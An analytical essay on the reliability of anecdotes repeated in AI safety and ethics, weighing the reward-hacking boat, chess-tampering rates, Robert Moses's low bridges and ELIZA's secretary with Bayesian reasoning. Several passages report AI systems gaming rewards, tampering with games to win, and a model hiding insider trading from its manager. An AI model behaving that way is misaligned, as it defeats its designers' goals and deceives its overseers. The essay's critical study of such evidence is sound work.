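# How reliable are the stories most often repeated in AI safety and AI ethics?

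## What the stories are used to prove and how to judge them

Arguments about the safety and ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) draw on theory, experiments and a small set of stories. Robert Moses, who ran New York's parks and parkways, allegedly built bridges too low for buses. Microsoft withdrew a chatbot named Tay after it posted abuse. American courts use a score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and critics have accused it of treating Black defendants unfairly. Lectures, textbooks and policy papers open with stories like these. A founding example is a story that a field repeatedly uses to introduce or justify one of its main claims. The more the claim depends on the story, the more it matters whether the story is sound.

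One founding example is a boat in a video game that drove in circles hitting targets instead of finishing its race. An article from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, says that the game "doesn't require the player to cross the finish line to win". OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the blog post that first told the story, mentions no such rule. OpenAI staff had trained a program to raise its score, which came from hitting targets, and had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The post reports that the boat scored highly but did not win. In the article's version, an odd rule of the race causes the circling, whereas in OpenAI's version the cause is a mistaken assumption by the people who chose what to measure.

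Reinforcement learning, chatbots and statistical risk scores recur in these stories. In reinforcement learning, a program, or agent, receives a number called the reward after it acts, and learns by trial and error to collect more reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for moving a mug towards the sink and loses it for breaking the mug. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure that designers train or test a system on, without doing what they wanted. The same robot, if rewarded for reducing visible clutter, might push everything under a table. A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Early chatbots followed hand-written rules, and current ones run on language models, which learn from very large amounts of text.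 A statistical risk score is a number that a formula computes from facts about a person, such as age and past arrests, to estimate how likely some later event is.

### Existence, frequency and cause

An existence claim is that something can happen, or has happened at least once. A frequency claim is that it happens often, or at a stated rate. A cause claim is that an event happened for a particular reason, such as someone's intention. Writers easily shift from one kind of claim to another because the same anecdote can accompany any of them.

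Sometimes a story only illustrates a point that has other support. DeepMind (2020) used the boat this way in a discussion of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means that every position in the game has a fixed value and the agent earns only the change in value as it moves, so a loop back to the start earns nothing. The circling boat makes the problem easy to picture, but the mathematics would hold even if OpenAI had invented the story.

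One verified case is enough to prove an existence claim. A single genuine counterexample refutes the belief that no agent could score highly while ignoring its designers' purpose, however many well-behaved agents there are. But it is almost no evidence of how often this happens, because we don't know how many cases it was drawn from. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) is a critique from the UK's AI Security Institute of research into whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. It describes a study that was careful not to claim too much from one case. In that study, a language model playing a stock trader acted on an insider tip and then hid the fact from its manager. The researchers called their single example an "existence proof" and declined to estimate how likely the behaviour was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues praise such caveats, but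 observe that they do not stop later writers from citing a paper as firmer evidence than it is.

A claim about how often models misbehave needs a count of cases. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, set language models to play chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them, and counted the games in which a model tampered with the game instead of playing it. Summerfield and colleagues cite a rate of 74 percent for OpenAI's o3 model and 8 percent for DeepSeek R1. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that the study's later revision gives 88 percent for o3 and 36 percent of 123 runs for the older o1-preview. Readers can dispute numbers like these. Summerfield and colleagues object that the definition of a hack included moves that were merely unexpected, which a weak player also makes.

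Even a sound count depends on the conditions that produced it. The chess games gave models an unbeatable opponent and an instruction to win. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, but found it harder than they expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit from one problem to another. GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily, though in a different kind of training. The chess games and the coding problems both fit the claim that language models can hack their tests, but someone who had heard of only one of them would get a very different impression of how often it happens.

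Getting from a rate in a test to a rate in the world takes a further step. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations in which users make such requests. Models had refused requests for sexual content and for violent or extremist content at similar rates, but estimated exposure to sexual content was about ten times higher because users ask for it more.

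Cause claims can be wrong even when the event undoubtedly happens, and happens every day. In the early twentieth century, crowds watched a horse named Clever Hans correctly answer arithmetic problems by stamping a hoof. It later emerged that his trainer was unknowingly cueing him by exhaling. More performances would have strengthened the existence and frequency claims, but the explanation that Hans was doing arithmetic would still have been wrong. Someone had to watch the trainer to tell the two explanations apart. The same problem arises whenever a writer infers what a program was trying to do from what it did, or infers an official's intent from what the official built.

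### Five questions for any story

The following questions apply to every founding example, whatever its subject.

1. What is the earliest source, that is, the first traceable account, on which later accounts depend?
2. Who saw the event, or what recorded it?
3. Can other people check the record?
4. What does the source establish?
5. What do retellings add?

A case from outside computing shows why the second and third matter. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee, Washoe, and teaching her American Sign Language. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". The witnesses had brought her up almost as their own child. According to Summerfield and colleagues, researchers in this field recorded the feats that impressed them most and did not work out how often such combinations would turn up by chance. The observation establishes only that Washoe made two signs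 in the presence of a swan. She would have looked the same whether she was coining a name for the swan or signing "water" and then "bird" because she could see both.

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, set out to document every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and he counted the signs. He wanted the project to succeed and hoped that Nim would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees in Africa. But hours of video showed him that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see, which a written anecdote about Nim's best day could not have revealed.

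The first and last questions depend on whether a later account is a retelling or independent corroboration. A retelling draws on an earlier account and adds no new evidence, while independent corroboration is evidence that does not derive from the earliest source, such as a second witness or a log file. The two can look identical in print, so telling them apart requires tracing where each came from. Dharna and colleagues did some of this tracing. Their call for submissions conceded that anecdotes in the field usually pass by word of mouth, so that "we do not know to what extent they are true". Their paper lists where each of its 26 anecdotes came from, with 16 new to the collection and 10 from the public record. For the boat, they list only OpenAI's post. That post is also the only report attached to *Incident 65* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI. A third list,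 by the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, calls the boat a "classic example", as Kotaku reported, and also credits it to OpenAI, so all three lists rely on one source.

### How far a story should move belief

Probability theory puts a figure on this. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

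Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader gives a story a 20 percent chance of having happened as described, then finds a witness's account of it. Witnesses are sometimes mistaken and sometimes embellish, so assume the account is five times as likely to exist if the event happened as if it did not. The odds rise from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of 56 percent. The reader then finds thirty books and articles that tell the story, all copied from that account. Their writers would have repeated it whether or not it was accurate, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 56 percent.

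| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 5 | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| One source and thirty retellings | 5 | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| Three independent sources | 125 | about 31 to 1 | 97% |
| Thirty independent sources | about 9 × 10²⁰ | about 2 × 10²⁰ to 1 | practically certain |

A reader who counts thirty retellings as thirty witnesses therefore uses the bottom row when the evidence supports only the second. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same limit for tests in which people try to provoke an AI system into failing, showing that relabelling, aggregating or reformatting a result cannot add to the evidence it carries. An author who goes back to the witness or obtains the log adds new evidence, which has its own likelihood ratio. People do not discount retellings unprompted. In the four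 experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, a 2019 psychology paper, participants were as confident in a conclusion when many reports had taken it from one primary source as when the reports drew on independent primary sources.

The odds form also shows why a single case can settle whether something is possible but not how often it happens. If a test wrongly reports a failure one time in a hundred, then on Kaur's account a failure that the testers can reproduce carries a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of the claim that the model is capable of it. If the question is instead whether the model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, one failure in 520 prompts favours the higher rate by a ratio of only 1.54, which would move an undecided reader from 50 percent to about 61. If the candidate rates are one in 100 and one in 200, the same result favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly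 seven, because a model that failed once in 100 prompts should have failed about five times. Anecdotes usually omit the number of prompts, so a reader cannot tell whether the failure favours the higher rate or the lower one.

### The selection of striking stories

These calculations assume that the evidence would have reached the reader whatever it showed, but stories are selected for what they show. Dharna and colleagues asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and also approached researchers who had told them a good story before. Krakovna's list includes only behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Both policies suit a catalogue of what can go wrong, but they leave out every case in which nothing went wrong.

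A collection of the field's best stories is very weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. Imagine that researchers carry out 100,000 training runs, and that either one run in 100 or one in 1,000 produces a spectacular piece of reward hacking. Finding a hack in a run picked at random would favour the higher rate with a likelihood ratio of 10. But if we ask the whole field for its best stories, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, because the field would have about 1,000 stories at the higher rate and about 100 at the lower, and either is enough to fill a collection of 26. The abstract of *AI Finds A Way* nonetheless ends with the hope that the work demonstrates that a tendency toward unexpected behaviour is "commonplace" in modern AI. That may be true, but 26 stories gathered in this way cannot show it. They do support the claim that such behaviour happens, with examples from several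 branches of the field.

Selection can also lower the chance that a particular story is true, because an embellished account is likely to be more striking than an accurate one, and so more likely to spread. If inaccurate accounts are twice as likely as accurate ones to spread, the likelihood ratio of 5 in the earlier example falls to 2.5, and the reader's estimate should be 38 percent instead of 56. A record that others can check removes most of this effect, because a video or a complete log is equally hard to embellish whether the event was dull or astonishing.

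## Testimony recalled after decades: Robert Moses's low bridges

The best-known story about politics in technology is about Robert Moses, who directed public works in and around New York from the 1920s to the 1960s. As president of the Long Island State Park Commission, he created Jones Beach, a large ocean park, and a network of parkways (landscaped roads for private cars) that led to it. Other roads cross these parkways on unusually low bridges. In the story, Moses ordered them low so that buses could not pass beneath, because he wanted to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beach. The story depends on both the height of the bridges and the reason for it, and measuring the bridges can establish only the height.

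The political theorist Langdon Winner made the story famous in 1980 with his essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* He wrote that "some two hundred or so low-hanging overpasses", some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb, kept twelve-foot-tall buses off the roads beneath them. He took the motive from Moses's biographer, Robert Caro, and summed it up as "social class bias and racial prejudice". The bridges fill only three paragraphs of a long essay, but James Sumner, who taught it, remarked in a mailing-list exchange with Berry (2015) and others that his class discussions always ended up on the bridges. The story also opens *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a paper on attacks against machine-learning systems.

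### Why Winner needed a motive

Winner argued that a design can favour one group before anyone uses it. He was opposing the view that only people have politics and that equipment is neutral until somebody uses it. A low bridge blocks tall buses from the day it opens, whatever the police or the drivers think about who belongs at the beach. Winner needed only the clearance of the bridge and the height of the bus to show this.

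The motive lets Winner make a stronger claim, that an official built a social policy into the bridges so that it would outlast him. If Moses had kept the bridges low to save money, they would resemble the buses, sidewalks and buildings that shut out disabled people, which Winner put down to "long-standing neglect". They would exclude people just as much, and Winner thought that exclusion of that kind demanded a remedy, but they would not support the stronger claim. The German sociologist Bernward Joerges calls that claim the "strong" version of Winner's thesis. His *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) argued that the bridges were the only immediately plausible case Winner offered for it.

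Winner also gave the example of Cyrus McCormick II, who installed new moulding machines at his Chicago reaper works in the mid-1880s, at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines made worse castings than the skilled workers had, at a higher cost, and McCormick abandoned them after three years. By then he had used them to break the moulders' union. Winner could quote McCormick's aim, to "weed out the bad element among the men", but he had no comparable quotation from Moses.

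Much of the essay does not depend on either case. Winner wrote that recognising politics in a design does not require "conscious conspiracies or malicious intentions", and his longest example is a tomato-harvesting machine that nobody claimed was part of a plot. After it was introduced, the number of Californian tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. So the bridges matter most to readers who cite Winner for the cause claim that designers deliberately build prejudice into things.

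### Shapiro and Koppelman

The earliest source is Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974), published almost fifty years after work on the parkways began. Caro drew on more than 500 interviews, according to the Town of Babylon Historian's *Robert Moses Left A Tremendous Legacy* (2020), but Joerges could trace only two about the bridges.

One interview was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who worked closely with Moses and rose to run the park commission's staff. On Caro's account, Moses instructed Shapiro to build the bridges "too low for buses to pass". This is direct testimony, since Shapiro was describing an order given to him. Joerges notes that Shapiro spoke approvingly of Moses's determination to hold on to his vision of the parkways even after they had become congested. A loyal subordinate has little reason to invent a discreditable story, but Shapiro may not have thought it discreditable,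 and admirers tend to credit a great man with more foresight than he had. The main weakness is that Shapiro was recalling an instruction from decades earlier, and nobody else has reported hearing it.

Lee Koppelman, a regional planner on Long Island, told Caro about a drive along a parkway. He noticed how low one bridge seemed, pulled over at the next and measured it against his arm. Then he bought a yardstick and found that a third bridge was eleven feet high at the curb. "I knew right then what the old son of a gun had done," he recalled. His measurement is good evidence of the bridge's height, but he inferred the motive from it. He adds nothing to Shapiro's account of Moses's intent, because he neither heard Moses give an order nor saw one in writing.

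What Caro wrote about race is also narrower than most retellings. In the passage, which NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reproduces, he wrote that the bridges forced buses onto local roads, making the trip "discouragingly long and arduous". The sentences leading up to the bridges, which Joerges quotes, concern "poor and lower-middle-class families". Caro then wrote that Moses took "further measures" against Black visitors: buses needed permits to enter state parks, and Black groups found permits very hard to get, above all for Jones Beach. Winner's summary merges two obstacles that Caro describes separately on that page: the bridges, which hindered people without cars, and the permits, which hindered Black people.

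Caro later did the same. In a 2016 interview, excerpted in the blog post *Robert Moses Is A Racist Whatever*, he recalled Shapiro telling him that Moses did not want poor people, "particularly poor people of color", at Jones Beach, so Moses had a law passed to keep buses off the parkways. A law can be repealed, but Shapiro's next remark, as a commenter quotes it in MetaFilter's *I got to be an investigative reporter totally by accident* (2016), was that it is "very hard to tear down a bridge once it's up". This version gives the bridges a racial purpose and explains why Moses would not rely on the law alone. It depends on Caro recalling, more than forty years later, what Shapiro had told him from memory about the 1920s.

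Moses, who was still alive when the book came out, called Caro's views on engineering and transport "ridiculously amateurish, naive and infantile" in a furious 23-page typescript. He blamed them on a disgruntled young engineer at the City Planning Commission, a description that does not fit Shapiro.

### The case against the story

Joerges published his critique in *Social Studies of Science*, whose readers had been teaching the bridge story for nearly twenty years. His best argument is that American park authorities routinely barred trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles from parkways. Timothy Davis, a scholar of scenic roads, told him in a letter that the practice went back to the nineteenth century, when parks kept heavy wagons off their carriage drives. Joerges knew of one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, where bus companies won access after a long fight. He concluded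 that Moses could hardly have admitted buses to his parkways even if he had wanted to.

If so, the bridges excluded almost nobody whom the rules did not already exclude. That is a serious objection to the claim about the bridges' effect, but a much weaker one to the claim about intent, because Shapiro, as Caro remembered him in 2016, mentioned the ban himself and said that the bridges were there to make it permanent. An official who expects a later government to lift the ban has a reason to build low bridges. The ban is not evidence for or against Shapiro's account, since we would expect to find it either way.

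Joerges also pointed out that people could cross Long Island without using the parkways. Trains had run there since 1877, and ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways. This refutes the version of the story in which the bridges sealed off the coast, but Caro had already written that buses used the local roads. The railway also did not reach Jones Beach itself. The Long Island Rail Road proposed a branch line to the park, and Moses vetoed it. Joerges acknowledges the veto but doubts that it reveals class bias or racism.

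Joerges's third argument is cost. American civil engineers wrote to him that raising the bridges would have been very expensive, and pointless on roads closed to tall vehicles. He gives no estimates, so readers cannot tell how much Moses would have saved by building a foot or two lower. Joerges adds that Moses took care to fit each bridge to its surroundings, as part of an artificial landscape for city people to drive through. Wanting each bridge to suit its surroundings is not in itself a reason to make them all low.

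Much of this evidence is no easier to check than Caro's. The claim that buses were customarily banned comes from one letter, and the cost argument comes from others. Joerges admits that he relied on "possibly impressionistic findings" from correspondents for his statement that few poor Black people visit Jones Beach even today. His doubts about Caro's accuracy come partly from an interview with the Columbia historian Kenneth Jackson, who said that his students had checked episodes in the book over the years and found many of them doubtful or slanted. Joerges has no witness or document on the motive, and observes only that he could find no earlier source for it.

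His wording also varies. He calls the story "counterfactual" in the abstract and describes the bridges as "quite innocent" near the end. In between, he writes that Moses "may not" have built them to discriminate, and that it "could well have been so".

In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) objected to critics who had treated his first article as an attempt to establish what had really happened. He called it "a deliberate misreading" to suppose that he thought his version definitive. He said he had chosen revisionist historians of Moses "with care" to argue against theories that treat social order as the product of somebody's deliberate control. The first article had remarked that Caro and Winner "don't know what they are talking about", but he now said this was the opinion of Moses and the engineers, not his own. He also disclosed that a referee had found an early draft "a bit without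 proof", and that he had added the technical detail on request, though he felt it unbalanced the piece.

Sources chosen to support one side are weak evidence that the side is right. Joerges admitted choosing his sources this way, but he did so in a reply that few people cite. In the 2015 exchange that Berry joined, one participant pasted in the abstract of the first article as evidence that the story was a myth. Six years later, the *Washington Post*'s fact checker relied on Joerges for the same view.

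### Buses that did reach the beach

The British sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper answered Joerges in the same issue with an article called *Do Artefacts Have Ambivalence?* They had a timetable for buses to Jones Beach. According to Berry, they and the journal's editor discussed printing the timetable alone, as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published", but it appeared as a late addition at the back of their paper.

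They did not think the evidence settled the matter. In a passage Joerges quotes, they called it "tempting" to side with Moses on such evidence but declined to, because doing so would imply that somebody had established his true intentions. They compared the story to an urban legend that keeps changing and that no debunking can end. Sumner reports that some readers found this a useful reminder of how rarely historians find conclusive proof, while others thought the pair had avoided a question they should have answered. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* cites their article alongside Winner's in support of the story.

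A bus timetable deserves more weight than its jokey treatment suggests, because the company printed it for passengers at the time and had no stake in any argument about Moses. A library catalogue records one such leaflet, North Shore Bus Co.'s *Jones Beach State Park* (1937), which lists services from 30 May that year, starting from Flushing, in the New York borough of Queens, and from four places in neighbouring Nassau County. A New Yorker without a car could therefore get to Jones Beach by bus within ten years of the first parkway's opening. This contradicts any retelling in which the bridges made the trip impossible. It is compatible with Caro, who said that the buses took a slower route, and it has no bearing on what Moses told Shapiro in the 1920s.

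There is similar evidence from the beaches. Urban Residue's *Robert Moses and Buses at the Beach* (2014), a blog post, describes a bus terminal that Moses built at Orchard Beach in the Bronx and a similar one at Jones Beach. The blogger also mentioned bus shelters in the Rockaways, in Queens, but later added a correction saying that they had apparently served visitors to the World's Fair. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, found that Moses planned bus drop-off zones at Jacob Riis Park, also in the Rockaways, contrary to what Caro had written. Moses clearly did not object to buses at every beach, though he may still have objected to them at his favourite one.

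Two 1932 reports in the *New York Amsterdam News*, a Black newspaper, support Caro on the permits. The Town of Babylon Historian found them. In July the park commission announced that it would turn away party buses at Jones Beach on weekends and holidays, for lack of room, and would require a written permit on other days. In August the Mills Citizens' Voters League complained that the park had refused it a permit and directed it to Rockaway Beach instead. The park had told the League by telegram that reservations had closed. A League representative spoke of persistent claims of discrimination at Jones Beach. The governor passed the complaint to the commission, which did not respond.

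These reports are fully independent corroboration, since they appeared four decades before Caro's book. They record a complaint, not a finding, and crowding could explain a single refusal. But they show Black New Yorkers objecting at the time to the practice Caro later described. They also suggest that the park had a more precise way to turn Black groups away than a low bridge, which stops every tall vehicle regardless of who is on board.

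### Campanella's measurements

In 2017 Campanella measured bridges to test whether Moses's were lower than those on similar roads of the same period, as they ought to be if Moses had ordered them unusually low. *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017) quotes Campanella on his method. He chose three parkways north of the city on which Moses had not worked, and counted only arched stone or brick-clad structures that were complete or under construction when Moses began the Southern State Parkway, the main road towards Jones Beach. He compared the resulting 20 structures with the 20 original bridges on the Southern State between the city line and the Wantagh Parkway.

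| Parkway | Date | Structures | Average clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern State | first section opened 1927 | 20 | 2.73 m (eastbound) |
| Bronx River | completed 1925 | 7 | 2.94 m |
| Hutchinson River | opened 1927 | 7 | 3.08 m |
| Saw Mill River | initial portion 1926 | 6 | 3.13 m |

Bridges on the three older parkways average about 3.05 metres, so the Southern State's are about 32 centimetres (roughly a foot) lower. Four of them are under eight feet. Campanella concluded that "it appears that Sid Shapiro was right".

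This was a fair test, because Joerges's claim that Moses did nothing unusual would have looked much stronger if the Southern State's bridges had matched the others. But the bridges on one parkway share designers, a budget and a landscape, so comparing the forty bridges is closer to comparing one road against three. If bridge heights differed among the four parkways for reasons unconnected with buses, the Southern State would still have the lowest bridges one time in four. Going by rank alone, the result favours a deliberate order by a likelihood ratio of no more than 4, which would raise a prior probability of 20 percent to 50 percent at most. The size of the gap justifies going a little higher, since the Southern State's bridges are 21 centimetres lower than those on the next lowest parkway, while the other three parkways differ among themselves by only 19.

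It is less clear that the missing foot kept out any buses. Winner's twelve-foot bus would not fit under the average clearance on any of the four parkways. The lower bridges would have made a difference only to vehicles of intermediate height. A bus just under ten feet tall, for example, could have passed beneath a typical bridge on the Hutchinson River but not on the Southern State. The heights of the buses are also in dispute. Caro wrote that they were "exactly thirteen feet high", but Urban Residue objects that buses have for decades used the Holland Tunnel, which has a clearance of eleven feet six inches. Clearance also varies under a single arch, which is higher in the middle than at the side. On the Henry Hudson Parkway, another of Moses's roads, Caro gave the headroom as thirteen feet at most and eleven at the curb. To know whether the missing foot mattered, one would need the heights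 of the buses running in 1925 and the shape of each arch.

If Moses did order lower bridges than his neighbours built, he could have wanted to keep out trucks, buses or the people on the buses, or to save money. Cost is a plausible reason because much of southern Long Island is flat. On flat ground, builders must either lower the parkway or raise the crossing road, so every extra foot of clearance means moving more earth. Construction estimates might show whether lower bridges saved much money. Measurements of the bridges can't show that, or whether Moses built them low out of racial prejudice or to keep out trucks.

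Campanella wrote, in a passage that NYC Urbanism quotes, that keeping commercial vehicles off parkways was essential to their look and "had nothing to do with racial discrimination". He also noted that Moses's bridges copied earlier ones in Westchester. His case for a racial motive rests on other evidence about Moses, who complained of "scum floating up from Puerto Rico" and tried to discourage non-white visitors from certain parks and pools. But one road in Campanella's own comparison shows that a sponsor's views are only loosely connected to the height of the bridges. Madison Grant, who wrote the racist bestseller *The Passing of the Great Race*, championed the Bronx River Parkway, and its bridges are higher than Moses's.

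### The argument of 2021

In November 2021, while promoting a new infrastructure law, US transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg told reporters that if an underpass was too low for a bus carrying "mostly Black and Puerto Rican kids" to a New York beach, "that obviously reflects racism that went into those design choices". *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (Brasuell, 2021) collected the reactions. Senator Ted Cruz and Governor Ron DeSantis attacked the remark, and several journalists defended it, including Philip Bump in the *Washington Post*. Glenn Kessler, the *Post*'s fact checker, then talked to historians and found reputable scholars on both sides. He pointed out that Caro's notes name only Shapiro as the source for the order, and that nobody had produced written confirmation of it. Kessler advised Buttigieg to keep to what is "historically unimpeachable", and said that the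 *Post* had defended Buttigieg too hastily.

Jackson told Kessler that "Caro is wrong". According to *City Journal*, his reason was that Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of designing the bridges, had said that their height was due to cost. Vollmer, like Shapiro, was an associate of Moses. His account contradicts Shapiro's but does not outweigh it, because it is also a recollection and it reached the public through Jackson. Joerges, Jackson and *City Journal* are not three separate refutations, because Jackson had already supplied Joerges with doubts about Caro in 1996, Vollmer had given Joerges a copy of Moses's angry typescript, and the *City Journal* article is by a former student of Jackson's.

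According to the article, fewer than 5 percent of New Yorkers were African American in 1930, and large-scale migration from Puerto Rico was at least 15 to 20 years away. So most of the people without cars whom the bridges inconvenienced in their first decade were white and working-class. The Puerto Rican children in Buttigieg's version could have encountered the bridges later, but Moses can hardly have had them in mind in 1925. These figures weaken the claim that race was the main purpose more than the claim that class was.

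Campanella's measurements did not end the disagreement. NYC Urbanism says the measurements, Shapiro's account and the railway veto make it "clear" that Moses probably had the bridges lowered to keep out poorer and minority New Yorkers. *City Journal* accepts the measurements but argues that a difference in height does not prove prejudice. History News Network's *Robert Moses is Dead* calls the anecdote disputed and warns planners in its headline that turning Moses into a bogeyman keeps them from understanding racism.

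A document could still settle the question. Karbowiak and Antoville, in *Robert Moses Collection*, describe the surviving files of the park commission and the parkway authority, which a state archive keeps at Oyster Bay on Long Island. The New York Public Library's *Robert Moses papers* include correspondence, memoranda, maps and designs, and cover Jones Beach and the Long Island parkways. A written instruction about clearance would be the most valuable find. A cost estimate comparing two heights would be nearly as good, since it would show what options the designers thought they had. No such document has appeared in the published dispute, and Shapiro remains the only known witness to the order.

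### Clearance, effect and intent

The bridges are low. Koppelman and Campanella measured them decades apart, and anyone can measure them again. Those on the Southern State are lower on average than those on three comparable roads. The number of bridges is less certain than their height. Winner wrote of about two hundred, and Caro in 2016 spoke of 170 or 180.

The bridges probably had a real but modest exclusionary effect. People without cars had a longer and more awkward journey to Jones Beach, and Moses's choices were much of the reason. But the ban on buses would have kept them off the parkways whatever the height of the bridges, and buses reached the beach by other roads. The permits and the vetoed railway line probably kept more people away than the bridges did. Ticket prices may have done so too. In 1951 Moses told the mayor that an 80-cent one-way fare was "a major deterrent" that sent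 low-income families to crowded Coney Island. The bridges would have mattered more if a later government had tried to open the parkways to buses, which Shapiro said Moses was guarding against.

Moses more likely than not wanted the bridges to keep buses out. A close colleague with no evident grudge said so, and the measurements are what we would expect if he was right. It is unproven that Moses's main reason was to keep Black people away. He was a bigot, and there is evidence from 1932 that his park turned away a group that complained of racial discrimination. But the evidence that the bridges in particular had a racial purpose is Caro's memory of what Shapiro told him, and on the page where Caro first described the order, he linked the bridges to poverty and the permits to race.

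## One witness or no traceable event: Weizenbaum's secretary, the tank detector and the rogue drone

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), witnessed the event in his best-known story and published his account within about three years, whereas Sidney Shapiro described Moses's order to Robert Caro decades after hearing it. In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which many people regard as the first chatbot. His secretary typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. Writers on AI use the story to show how readily people treat a machine as though it understands them, and some go further and say that ELIZA fooled its users into thinking it was human. Weizenbaum's account is good evidence that the secretary made the request, but poor evidence of what she believed. Two other popular stories, the tank detector and the rogue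 drone, have no known event behind them.

### How ELIZA answered

ELIZA worked from a script, a list of keywords with rules attached. When a user typed a sentence, the program searched it for a keyword. One rule split the sentence into parts, and another put the parts into a new sentence, swapping words such as "my" and "me" for "your" and "you". In Weizenbaum's example, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, the program turns "I am blah" into "How long have you been blah", whatever "blah" means. If the program found no keyword, it replied with an empty remark such as "Please go on" or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

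The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting their words back to them. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, explained why he chose it. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", she assumes that he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Because users supplied the missing meaning in this way, Weizenbaum did not have to store facts about the world in the program. He pointed out that every reply except the last in his published sample conversation responds only to the sentence just before it, and that readers themselves supply any other continuity they notice.

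### Two accounts of one request

According to the 1967 paper, the secretary had watched Weizenbaum work on the program for a long time, and one day she asked permission to talk to it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote. He watched her type a few sentences. Then she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum presented this as a success for the program, which had maintained "the illusion of understanding".

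He told the story again in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), a book that warned against trusting computers with human decisions. Berry and Ciston (2024), who have searched for the secretary's identity, quote both versions. In the 1976 version, she "surely knew it to be merely a computer program", and she asks him to leave after a few exchanges. Weizenbaum now used her as an example of how deeply people became emotionally involved with ELIZA. He added that a short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

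Weizenbaum's account of the event hardly changed in nine years, but his interpretation did. He also left out that he had been watching her type. An employee whose boss is reading over her shoulder may want him to leave regardless of what program she is using. Weizenbaum made this more likely by telling new users of DOCTOR to imagine a problem of the kind they would take to a psychiatrist and to stay in that role. People want privacy for a diary without believing that the diary understands them. The secretary would probably have wanted to be alone with ELIZA if she felt that it understood her, but she might have wanted that just as much if she merely disliked being watched. Her request is therefore very weak evidence for one explanation over the other. Weizenbaum inferred a state of mind from something he saw, as Lee Koppelman did when he measured the bridge.

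Weizenbaum was already interested in illusions of this kind. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, quotes a 1962 article in which Weizenbaum described a program for the board game gomoku and admired its "wonderful illusion of spontaneity". Weizenbaum also wrote there that anyone who writes an artificially intelligent program is setting out to fool some observers for some time. This interest helps to explain why he thought of illusion before embarrassment, but it is no reason to doubt that the secretary spoke to him.

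Later writers have added details that appear in neither account. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, the secretary "insisted" that Weizenbaum leave. According to *To chat or bot to chat*, a 2023 paper on chatbots in mental health, she began disclosing personal matters, although Weizenbaum did not report what she typed. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* places her request in the middle of the published sample conversation, which makes her the unhappy woman in that conversation whose boyfriend has sent her for help.

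Weizenbaum attributed that conversation to a "young lady" and did not say she was his secretary. Berry and Ciston found a version in the MIT archives, dated 22 March 1965, in which the user hopes to get along with "father", whereas in the published version she hopes to get along with "my mother". They think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations. So the published transcript is probably edited, and it probably doesn't record the famous incident with his secretary.

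### The search for the secretary

In *Weizenbaum's secretary*, McCarty (2023) asked fellow scholars for the secretary's name and called the anecdote "apparently true". Berry and Ciston went through the lists of support staff at Project MAC, the MIT research programme where Weizenbaum worked. Their team had wondered whether he invented her or combined several women, because he enjoyed fooling people and then revealing the trick. They concluded that a secretary had used ELIZA, but they based this on Weizenbaum's own words from 1967.

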